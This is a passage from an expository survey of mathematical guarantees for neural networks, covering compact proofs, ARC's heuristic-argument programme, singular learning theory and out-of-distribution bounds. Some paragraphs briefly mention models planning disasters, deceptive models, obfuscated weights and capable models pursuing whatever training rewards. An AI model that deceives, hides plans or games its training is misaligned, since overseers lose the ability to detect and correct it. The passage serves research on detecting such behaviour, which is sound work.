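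The brute-force program runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues needed only one insight to shorten it: the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, so everything else is potential interference. Whether a wrong answer beats the right one depends on a sum with one term for each number in the input. In the input 5, 17, 42, 9, we can therefore replace both 5 and 17 with whichever of them helps the wrong answer more. If the network is right on 5, 5, 42, 9 and on 17, 17, 42, 9, it must also be right on the original, apart from small effects of order, which the program handles by assuming the worst order. The program then has to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other. This gives roughly 64^3 cases however long the input is, so they call it the cubic proof.

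Still shorter proofs have to avoid checking every such triple. They use the fact that the attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the input. The program can therefore group all the numbers well below the largest and treat each as the most damaging one in the group. It also has to bound different parts of the network separately, which can make the guarantee much weaker than necessary. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score on certain inputs and another part subtracts 10 on the same inputs. Their effects cancel, but adding their separate worst cases, 0 and −10, gives −10. Moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking any worst cases reduces this loss, and this change alone doubled the guarantee.

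| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

The brute-force figure looks too high, because it implies about 8 million operations per run for a network with 8,320 weights. But even at 100,000 operations per run, the cubic proof would be about 50,000 times shorter. Its advantage grows with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With 20 numbers there are about 10^36 possible inputs, far too many to run, but the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% and took under two minutes.

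They tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the sub-cubic kind. When proofs relied on the same simplification, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that fitted it more closely, which supports the idea that proofs can be used to grade explanations. Across all the strategies, however, proofs that used more understanding gave worse guarantees, because they relied on shorter descriptions of the network, which leave more out. Grading an explanation therefore requires considering both the proof's length and the guarantee's tightness.

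Because the program works case by case, these proofs can also bound accuracy on distributions other than the training distribution by changing how much each case counts, though the new guarantee may be weak. For example, the networks copy numbers below about 7 unreliably. This hardly matters when the inputs are uniformly random, since all four numbers are that small only about 0.014% of the time. If all the inputs after release were of this kind, the network might often be wrong, and the guarantee would be weaker to match. The method also requires a list of possible inputs and a definition of the right answer, both of which are easy to supply for a task like this one.

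### Why small errors are expensive to bound

Suppose the right answer's score leads by 20, and 10,000 small terms, each +0.01 or −0.01, are added to that lead. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 1 in size. The chance that they cancel the lead is less than 1 in 10^86. But if every term were negative, the sum would be −100. A proof that uses only the size of each term has to allow for −100, so it can't guarantee the right answer. Adding up the actual terms would show whether the answer is right for one input, but the terms change from input to input, and repeating the sum for each one is brute force again.

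Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their small networks. A network's attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights. One pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. After they removed the main patterns, the remainder looked like random noise. In the network they examined most closely, this noise changes the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is harmless.

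To find 1.85, however, they had to multiply the four tables out, which would make the proof too long. Their best bound that avoids the full multiplication is 5.67. A faster one, which takes time proportional to the number of weights, gives 97, as if the noise could make a number look 14 larger than it is. The crudest gives 2,732, which is useless. Using 97 instead of 5.67 cut the guaranteed accuracy for the same network from 64% to 29%.

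Gross acknowledges to Filan that multiplying weight matrices takes a manageable amount of computation, even in a large model. The amount increases sharply when activation functions such as ReLU come between the matrices, because the proof then has to cover all the ways in which they might interact. He thinks this soon takes as much computation as running the model on every input.

### From toy tasks towards language models

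Two follow-up projects, which Gross describes in the same interview, applied the method to networks that do use ReLU. One network adds numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Its hidden units approximate the area under a curve, each contributing roughly one thin rectangle. The team could prove that this works, but the bound was loose because nobody understood why the rectangles that are too tall compensate so well for those that are too short. Other networks had learned to combine mathematical symmetries, such as rotations and reflections. For these, the researchers could describe an idealised network and show with little computation that it gives the right answers. Nearly all of the proof bounded the gap between the ideal network and the real one.

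*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to test explanations found by other methods, because more accurate and simpler explanations give better proofs. It is less clear whether anyone can use compact proofs on a large model. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck is that researchers have so far written each proof by hand.

That paper tries to avoid this problem by using crosscoders, which are trained to redescribe a network's activity, across all its layers at once, as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Gross outlines how a crosscoder could supply most of a proof automatically. One first works out how accurate the model would be if the crosscoder's description were perfect, and then bounds the description's error. One does this for each feature, rather than separately for every input, and checks how much the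 features in each pair interfere with each other. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, but this may still be far fewer than the number of inputs. Gross expected the resulting bounds for a language model to be "almost certainly" vacuous. His team therefore planned to stop short of a full proof and use the sizes of the interference terms to find where the explanation is incomplete. This is useful for interpretability but doesn't guarantee the model's accuracy.

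### Should one give up on strict proof?

ARC's heuristic arguments are designed for cases where many small terms have no known connection. In the example above, presuming that the terms are independent gives a typical sum of about 1 instead of the worst case of 100. A strict proof has to show why the terms cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, comprehensible explanation of why the errors don't build up. They suggest heuristic guarantees as a possible solution.

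Gross nevertheless told Filan that he had not yet met a "fundamental total obstacle" to scaling proofs up. His main idea is to change the network. Further training could suppress noise that serves no purpose. Other noise comes from parts of the network that are useful elsewhere, so removing it would do harm. In those cases he would replace random arrangements with systematic ones. For example, a network might store thousands of concepts as random directions in a high-dimensional space. Almost all pairs of directions would be nearly at right angles, so the concepts would hardly interfere, but proving this means checking every pair. If the directions followed a regular design, one general theorem could cover all the pairs.

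This is a reasonable plan for a model that controls something dangerous, where a developer might accept worse performance to get a proof. It doesn't address ARC's worry about models as developers actually train them. Gross doesn't expect useful compact proofs about such models, beyond small savings such as treating two capitalisations of the same word as one case. He thinks researchers could compromise by proving what they can about the structured parts of a network and using probabilistic estimates for the rest. He stresses that this is his own view of heuristic arguments, not ARC's.

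General-purpose verification tools don't use an explanation of how the network works. Most of them prove local robustness, meaning that no small change to one particular input, such as slightly altering each pixel of a photograph, can change the network's answer. They pass a range of possible values through the network layer by layer, and split into separate cases when a unit could be either on or off. The ranges soon become too wide. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, a tool that treats the two terms of x − x separately gets a range from −2 to 2, although the result is always 0. Splitting into more cases narrows the ranges, but the number of cases can grow exponentially, as expected for an NP-hard problem. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends local guarantees to the inside of pretrained transformers, for example by certifying that an attention head gives most weight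 to the same tokens when the input changes slightly. Each such certificate covers only inputs close to one particular input. Current methods are still very far from guarantees about the behaviour of a whole system. Gross and colleagues noted in 2024 that engineers had formally verified very few large software projects of any kind, none of them comparable to a large transformer.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

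ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, suggests that even tiny networks are hard to understand completely. ARC trained them on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC defines an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs, which is less than a proof.

ARC scores an explanation in two ways. The first compares the squared error of the explanation's estimate with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many versions of the network, made by adding random noise to its weights.

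The second score, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A result that had one chance in 2^n of happening by luck counts as n bits of surprise. The total is the surprise of the facts the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once we accept the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. That number can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the network's weights.

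The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail has 10 weights. Its task is to find the second-largest of two numbers, x0 and x1, which is the smaller one. It is wrong on about 1 in 13,000 inputs. Its answer depends on whether a0·x0 − a1·x1 is positive, where a0 and a1 are positive numbers that take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, knowing whether a0 or a1 is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. The other two regions contain the line where x0 = x1, and there a0 and a1 are equal to within about one part in 2^11. The network can therefore go wrong only in a sliver beside that line, which makes up about 1/(2π × 2^11) of the inputs, or 1 in 13,000.

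Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them exceed 1 in absolute value, takes 14 bits. Comparing a0 with a1 in four regions takes 4 more, and the two near-equalities take 11 each. The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. ARC thinks it plausible that training had to do about this much work, mainly to make the coefficients so nearly equal. Running the network on 1,000 inputs and getting the right answer every time would use about 1,000 bits, because a coin flip would be right half the time. The ten weights take up only 320 bits, at 32 bits each, so no amount of successful testing would count as full understanding.

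Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 weights that takes three numbers as input, ARC used approximate symmetries to handle several regions at once. The resulting estimate roughly matches the one from sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the first network.

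The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time. It takes ten numbers, one at a time, and updates the same 16 hidden units after each. ARC worked out what five of the units do. One stores the largest number before the latest, and another stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. After 3, 7, 5, 9, the first holds 7 and the second holds 2. But ARC's description of the five units is only approximate, and most of the other 11 have connections too dense to interpret in this way. ARC has also built a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy, using 22 hidden units, but it hasn't shown that the trained network works the same way, or turned what it knows into an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

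Gross and colleagues proved a guarantee for a network with 8,320 weights, while ARC can't explain one with 432. This is partly because the larger network has a simpler structure: it has no ReLU units and applies attention once, whereas ARC's applies 16 ReLU units ten times. ARC also needs an estimate that can compete with sampling, whereas a lower bound can be valuable without being close. Treated as an estimate of 99.92%, the cubic proof's 95.3% is off by 4.6 percentage points, while running a network like ARC's on a single random input typically gives an error of only 2.8 points. ARC says that matching sampling on the 432-weight network would be a major research breakthrough.

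## Whether the explanation of a trained network can be found

Even if every trained network has a good explanation, finding it could take far more computation than training the network did. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who became ARC's executive director again in August 2026, says he thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything that computers do. But he puts the chance that we can feasibly find them for neural networks at less than 50%.

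His hope rests on the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of surprising facts by hand and have usually been able to explain them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, so perhaps it could also find the explanations, if researchers knew how to set up the search. The analogy is encouraging but loose, because mathematicians can spend decades on one explanation and drop problems that look hopeless, whereas an alignment method has to keep up with every training run.

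### Explaining a network while it trains

The Alignment Research Center's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle also covers how to find the advice. Let T be a training algorithm that takes a string s of random bits, which determines the starting weights and the choice of training examples at each step, and outputs the trained weights θ. Under this principle, every T has an explaining algorithm E that takes the same s, runs for at most a constant times as long as T, and outputs advice π. Given θ and π, the estimator must match sampling for the same computing time, on average over both the contexts c and the random strings s.

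Because E has s, it can follow every step of the training. The original principle is the extreme case in which neither algorithm has a time limit, so T can pick the worst possible weights and E can pick the most helpful advice. ARC thinks that for any limit on T's time or memory, some E can do its job within the same limit. If E takes as long as T, producing and explaining a model takes twice as long as producing it alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

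Unlike the verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture, the estimator doesn't have to check the advice. To see why, suppose T draws 1,000 random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. If each network's average depends on 2,500 effectively random coin flips, it will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.01, and the highest of the 1,000 will be about 0.53. Nothing in that network's structure explains the excess, which is due to luck. But E followed the search, so it can record in the advice that this network is unusually lucky. ARC considered requiring advice that the estimator can check, but that would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which is infeasible for a model with billions of them.

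Following the training is also ARC's answer to obfuscation, which could make a finished network unreadable. Mike Winer, the ARC researcher who wrote *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, thinks nobody could extract everything a model knows from its finished weights. During training, however, E could add each new fact to the advice as the model learns it. If the model later planned a disaster using chemistry that no human knew, the advice would include that chemistry, and the estimated chance of a disaster would rise. Winer says it is "very loosely correct" to compare this to training a second model known to be honest.

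The plan can't help someone who has only the finished weights, such as a company that downloads a model and suspects tampering. It also assumes that structure is easier to recognise as it forms than afterwards. That is clearly true if someone writes a readable program and obfuscates it in a final step, because the record then includes the readable version. It is less clear for gradient descent, which can change billions of weights slightly at every step without any single step corresponding to a new fact.

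### Networks with one trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network uses a network with two layers of weights. The first layer connects the inputs to a very wide hidden layer, and its weights are random. The second connects the hidden layer to a single output, and training changes only this layer's weights.

Cumulant propagation can fail here, because with some choices of second-layer weights the high-order cumulants matter most. In 2025 ARC described an alternative that approximates the sum reaching the output unit by a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of the first-degree terms form a list, those of the second-degree terms a square array, those of the third-degree terms a cube, and so on. One can write the mean, variance and higher cumulants of the sum as infinite series of products of these arrays, and use those cumulants to estimate the average output.

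The tables serve as the advice. With 100 inputs, the cube has a million entries, about as many as the second-layer weights in a network with a million hidden units. The advice can therefore be short enough if the hidden layer is wide enough. Each table is a sum over the hidden units, with the second-layer weights as multipliers, so it changes in a simple way when training adjusts those weights. ARC believes E could learn the tables in parallel with training.

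Adding up the series is harder. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is vastly larger than the number of inputs. For layers that are large but not that large, ARC had made partial progress and was looking for quick ways to recognise terms too small to matter.

The Alignment Research Center compares the theorem by Wu and colleagues on wide random networks to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The next step would be a rule for updating the advice after each step of gradient descent, so that it identifies the cumulants that matter at that point. ARC expects this to be much harder. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, someone replying on ARC's behalf says that explaining the tiny networks in AlgZoo would be "a huge milestone".

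### Can a short digest replace the record of training?

E may read the whole record of a training run, but its advice can't be much longer than the weights. Eric Neyman of ARC has asked whether a digest of that length can always replace the full record, and Aaronson states the question abstractly. Let x be a string of n² bits representing the training data and random choices, and let f(x) be the trained model, which has n bits. Some facts about the model depend only on f(x) but can be computed quickly only with x. Is there always a digest of x that is quick to compute, has length proportional to n, and makes the same facts quick to compute?

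Aaronson's candidate counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes, choose a base b, and let f(x) be b^x mod N, the remainder when b^x is divided by N. The facts to compute are the values of c^x mod N for other bases c. None of the bases may share a factor with N, and the powers of b must take at least as long to repeat as those of any other base, so that b^x mod N determines these values. They are easy to compute from x, but nobody knows a fast way to compute them from b^x mod N alone.

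For N = 33, b = 2 and x = 47 (101111 in binary), a computer can find 2^47 mod 33 by reading the binary digits of x one at a time. It starts with 2. For each digit after the first, it squares the current value, doubles the result if the digit is 1, and keeps the remainder on division by 33. This is a little like training, because the data arrive piece by piece while the "model" stays small.

| Digits read | x so far | Model: 2^x mod 33 | Digest: x mod 20 |
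|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 101 | 5 | 32 | 5 |
| 1011 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| 10111 | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| 101111 | 47 | 29 | 7 |

The digest works because 33 = 3 × 11. For any base that shares no factor with 33, adding φ(33) = (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 to the exponent doesn't change the remainder on division by 33. The exponent x therefore matters only through its remainder on division by 20, which is 7. For example, 2^47 and 2^7 = 128 both leave remainder 29, and 5^47 and 5^7 = 78,125 both leave remainder 14.

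With primes of 1,000 bits each, x would have a million bits and the digest only about 2,000. But computing the digest requires φ(N), and anyone who knows φ(N) can work out the primes. In the example, the two primes must add up to 33 + 1 − 20 = 14 and multiply to 33, so they are 3 and 11. Finding φ(N) for a large N therefore means factoring N, and nobody knows how to do that quickly on an ordinary computer.

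This isn't yet a disproof, because there might be another short digest that doesn't require φ(N), although Aaronson sees no way to compute one. A large quantum computer could also factor N. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Geoffroy Couteau suggests a version that should withstand quantum computers, in which the training process computes on encrypted data. A short digest then exists, but extracting it would require breaking the encryption. Aaronson objects that someone must first have encrypted a secret key, and that a full record of training would presumably include how they did it. The RSA version avoids this problem if one can pick N without knowing its factors.

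Even a proven counterexample might not defeat ARC's plan. The train-and-explain principle requires only estimates that are as good as sampling on average, not every fact that the full record would reveal. Ordinary training also has no obvious equivalent of the hidden primes. But the example shows how updating the advice step by step could fail. Someone who knows the number 20 can update the digest at every step in the table, but anyone else has to keep all of x.

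### Advice as compression

Winer's best guess is that good advice is a kind of compressed description of the weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have very low complexity, while the record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. But the coin flips have no structure, and the phrase "a million coin flips" describes everything important about them. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the structure, and is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. The zeros and the coin flips both have low sophistication.

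Any string with a surprising property has a shorter description. If one in 2^100 of the 1,000-bit strings has some property, then 2^900 of them have it, and we can identify any of these by naming the property and giving a 900-bit number. However, decoding that description might mean searching through all 2^1000 strings. ARC therefore wants compression that is *efficient*, meaning that a much shorter program rebuilds the weights in time proportional to their length.

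ARC would first look for an estimator that works without advice on any network whose weights have no efficient compression, hoping that such networks behave like random ones. For any other network, the advice would be the compressed form of the weights. The estimator would check that this form rebuilds the weights, then analyse it instead of the original network. The idea applies most directly to designs that can run any program, such as recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights. This is one reason ARC thinks a good estimator for random recurrent networks would be major progress.

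AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, shows why one compressed description may not be enough. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed fit into a short program, and together they determine every weight. But rebuilding the weights from that program means repeating the entire training run. Winer, who admits that his thoughts on this are half-baked, suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last and quicker to run.

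ARC has also found a flaw in the simple version of the idea. A network might begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights and then run the result as a program. Suppose someone tried about a billion random settings of the weights until the result began with 30 zeros. The weights would still look random, so compressing them would miss this very unusual feature of the program. The advice would have to describe the program itself. Even when a useful compression exists, ARC says it is unclear whether E could find it as fast as T finds the weights.

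Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that good toy examples would be "a huge win" and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Toy examples seem the right test, since nobody has reason to expect a large language model to be easier to explain than a toy. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

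An estimate of how a model behaves also depends on what people ask it, and we can't tell from the weights how often users want homework help or relationship advice. Winer is content to learn this from samples because, data poisoning aside, nobody has optimised the world's data to fool us. ARC has spent very little time on this part of the problem.

### Singular learning theory

Another group starts from the training data. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside a network, and that these structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. Nearly all current alignment methods work by changing the training data in some way, so they think alignment requires understanding both steps. Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two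 decades.

Singular learning theory studies the loss landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a point and the loss is its height. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. In a neural network the lowest points are usually not isolated, because many settings compute the same function. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the example of a "dead" ReLU unit, whose weighted sum of inputs is always negative. The unit always outputs 0, so the weight on its output can take any value without affecting the loss.

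The central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed loss falls. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the values within 0.0001 of the minimum form an interval 0.02 wide, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval is 0.2 wide and λ is 1/4. A weight that affects the loss quadratically, as in the first example, adds 1/2 to λ, while one that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. So λ measures how much of its flexibility a network uses. Hoogland compares λ to the length of the program that the network has learned.

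The theory's main results are about Bayesian learners, which assign a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. With n examples, such a learner's expected loss on fresh data from the same distribution exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n. The classical formula uses half the number of weights in place of λ, which gives an excess of 0.5 for a billion weights and a billion examples. If λ were only a million, the excess would be 0.001. A small λ could explain why large networks do so much better on fresh data than the classical formula predicts.

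A Bayesian learner also trades accuracy against simplicity. It favours regions of the landscape with a low *free energy*, which is approximately

n × (lowest training loss in the region) + λ × ln n.

Suppose a simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher than a complicated one's, but its λ is 50 lower. Ignoring smaller terms, the learner favours the simple solution while n/ln n is below 50/0.01 = 5,000, which holds up to about 54,500 examples. With more data it switches to the complicated one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the complicated solution might be the conduct developers intended, with all its exceptions and fine distinctions, and the simple one a shortcut that works on most training examples. A model could then learn the shortcut even though the data specify good conduct perfectly.

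### Evidence from real networks, and objections

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which doesn't always lead to the weights that a Bayesian learner considers most probable. Proponents of the theory acknowledge this gap and rely on experiments to show that its predictions also hold for gradient descent. In one experiment, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to work out a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The networks first approached a solution that generalises, with a lower estimated λ, and later settled on one that memorises, with a higher λ. The theory predicts this order if the number of training steps is treated as n. The simpler solution generalised in this case, so a preference for simplicity can help generalisation as well as harm it.

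By September 2025, Hoogland and his colleagues were also using the theory to look for structure inside language models. They calculate a "susceptibility", which is how the loss associated with one component, such as an attention head, would respond if a particular training example counted slightly more. They put the susceptibilities for many examples and components in a large table, then use a standard technique to split it into its main patterns. The second strongest pattern separated the heads in the induction circuit from all the others. This circuit continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, for example, it helps the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Researchers already knew about this circuit, so the result is a check on the method. In an image model, a similar calculation grouped aquatic mammals, snakes and birds separately, in line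 with the known hierarchy of the categories.

Susceptibilities give the first term in a series that describes the effect of a small change in the training data. For larger changes, Hoogland suggests calculating further terms, and he hopes that only a few will matter. This hope looks optimistic for deception, because the series describes how different training data would have changed a model, whereas a developer needs to know what the existing model will do on prompts that its training may never have included. Hoogland would answer that the same measurements reveal a model's internal structure, which might distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one. The experiments he describes identify circuits and categories, which is much less than identifying deception.

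Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that alignment may not need a theory, since trial and error has brought machine learning this far. They reply that engineers developed the steam engine by tinkering, until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison shows that theory can become necessary, but not that this is the right theory. The second objection is that networks may be too complicated to understand as well as safety requires. They concede that this is "quite plausible" but answer mainly that other sciences have overcome problems that once looked impossible. They also point out that reinforcement learning will need new mathematics, because the model's actions affect the data it learns from.

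Christiano has a different doubt about research on how networks generalise. He doesn't mention singular learning theory, but his argument applies to it. Sufficiently capable models might all end up doing whatever training is most likely to reward, however developers adjust the details. Knowing how data shape a model's structure wouldn't then be enough to prevent that behaviour. He regards ARC's approach as the most promising backup for that case, because training against ARC's estimates would change what training rewards.

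## The case that assumptions about features give guarantees on new data

Like the classical theorem, singular learning theory's formula for the loss on fresh data assumes that the data come from the training distribution. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) opens with an example showing why a guarantee about data from any other distribution needs an extra assumption.

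Suppose someone trains a network to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The developer wants the network to learn x, but the rule "x XOR y" fits the training photographs equally well. It matches x when the pixel is red, but when the pixel is yellow it calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat. More photographs with a red pixel wouldn't help, because the two rules agree on all of them. A network can also represent the second rule almost as easily as the first.

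Nobody expects a real classifier to fail like this, yet PAC learning can't explain why it doesn't. Aaronson and colleagues recognise the problem as a modern version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, Goodman defined an object as "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which predict different colours for an emerald first examined after t. (No emerald has to change colour. Aaronson and colleagues describe grue as "green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter", which is slightly different but raises the same difficulty.)

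A preference for simple rules favours green over grue only if we have already decided which terms count as basic. Grue may seem contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered this objection by defining "bleen" in the same way with the colours swapped. Someone whose language had only "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so to that person green would seem contrived.

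### A bound based on how different the data look

Research on domain adaptation studies how to train a model on one distribution and use it on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on email from one group of users and then used by someone new. The learner has labelled examples from the training distribution, but perhaps only unlabelled ones from the test distribution. For every rule h in a class H, they proved that

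test error of h ≤ training error of h + discrepancy + λ.

Here "training error" means the error on the whole training distribution, not just on the sample. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in H achieves. Any two rules in H disagree at some rate on training data and at some rate on test data. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of rules in H.

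To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the lowest joint error. On the test data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the test data exceeds their rate on the training data by at most the discrepancy. On the training data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, if the training error is 3%, the discrepancy is 10% and λ is 4%, the test error is at most 17%.

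The bound is attractive partly because the learner can estimate the discrepancy without test labels. The learner tries to tell training inputs from test inputs, using only questions of the form "do these two rules disagree here?". If even the best such question separates them little better than guessing, the discrepancy is small. But the estimate needs a lot of data. For a class with VC dimension 10 and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the allowance for sampling error adds about 0.2 to the bound. Finding the best question is also computationally infeasible for most classes, and a weaker search makes the discrepancy look smaller than it is. Measuring λ requires labels from the test distribution.

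Even when we know the discrepancy exactly, it often gives no useful bound. In the corner-pixel example, x and x XOR y never disagree on the training photographs and always disagree on the yellow-cornered ones, so the discrepancy is 100%. The bound therefore allows an error of 100% even for a network that has learned x, which gets every photograph right. The bound is this loose because it allows for the worst pair of rules in the class, although we only need to know whether the learned rule disagrees with a good one. A more flexible class contains more pairs, and a network flexible enough to detect any change in the data will usually have a discrepancy close to 100%. Aaronson and colleagues think the discrepancy is almost never small in the cases that matter in practice.

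### What no algorithm can do

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that an algorithm cannot, in general, avoid these terms by using the unlabelled test inputs, even if the correct label for any given input is the same in training and testing. Researchers call that assumption covariate shift, and much work on domain adaptation relies on it.

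In a version of one of their examples, the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000. Training uses only odd numbers, all with the label 0, and testing uses only even numbers. The available rules are thresholds, which output 1 below some number and 0 from there on. Two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, which contains equally many odd and even numbers, give or take one, so the discrepancy is only 0.1%. But the even numbers might all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and the learner's data are the same either way. Whatever rule it outputs, the error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no number appears in both training and testing. If the even numbers have the label 1, the condition that fails is that λ is small, since no threshold does well on both the odd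 and the even numbers.

Ben-David and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee success in the opposite case, where λ is small but the discrepancy is large. A small discrepancy and a small λ together are enough for a guarantee, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the test data. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All the test inputs are above 0.9. The best single threshold for the training data is 0.7, which predicts 0 for every test input. After reweighting, only the examples above 0.9 count, and the learner predicts 1 instead. If the test labels are 1, this reduces the error from 100% to zero. If they are 0, it raises the error from zero to 100%. The learner can't tell which case it is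 in. (The second case breaks covariate shift, but one can repair this by alternating training and test points, as with the odd and even numbers.)

Stronger assumptions don't necessarily make the problem manageable. According to *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012), the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if the two distributions are closely related and some rule in a small class labels the test data perfectly.

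One can instead assume that something about the inputs stays the same. A well-known proposal, invariant risk minimisation, uses several training environments and looks for a description of the inputs for which the same rule is best in all of them. If one camera produced red corners and another yellow ones, that would expose the x XOR y rule. Other methods look for a description whose overall distribution is the same in training and testing, but this can fail when the mix of labels changes. If half the training photographs show cats, a classifier that uses such a description and labels all of them correctly will also label half the test photographs "cat". If 90% of the test photographs show cats, it gets at least 40% of them wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore assumes only that some description has the same distribution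 for cats in training as for cats in testing, and likewise for dogs. This assumption gives guarantees for any classifier and allows the proportion of cats to change.

### When the test data overlap with the training data

Aaronson and colleagues start with a case that needs no assumption about features. They use the weight ratio, from Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner's *Domain adaptation* (2012). For each set of inputs that makes up at least a fraction ε of the test data, they divide the set's share of the training data by its share of the test data. The weight ratio ρ is the greatest lower bound of these values.

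If a rule is wrong on a fraction ε of the test data, it must be wrong on at least ρε of the training data. So getting the training error below ρε is enough to get the test error below ε, and the classical theorem gives the number of examples needed for that. In the earlier example, 351 men were enough to learn the rectangle describing men of medium build with 5% error and 95% confidence. Suppose we want the same accuracy and confidence in a new population, and no group that makes up 5% or more of the new population is over ten times as common as in the old one. Then ρ is at least 0.1, so we need an error of 0.5% in the old population, and 3,506 men are enough.

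But the theorem gives no guarantee if a substantial part of the test data never occurs in training. Here the test data consists entirely of photographs with yellow corners, and the training data contains none, so ρ is zero and no number of training examples is enough.

### The theorem for sparse rules

To deal with this case, Aaronson and colleagues divide each input into n features and call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. They assume that the true rule f is k-sparse and that the learner outputs a k-sparse rule h that fits all the training examples. Let d be the VC dimension of the available rules on any fixed set of k features. Their theorem requires the number of examples to be at least

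C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such h then has an error of at most ε on the training distribution. It also has an error of at most ε on every test distribution in which the features used by f or h have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features can change in any way at all.

The proof has two steps. First, the classical theorem guarantees that h and f disagree on at most a fraction ε of the training distribution. Second, whether they disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, so if the joint distribution of those features is the same in the new data, h and f disagree at the same rate there.

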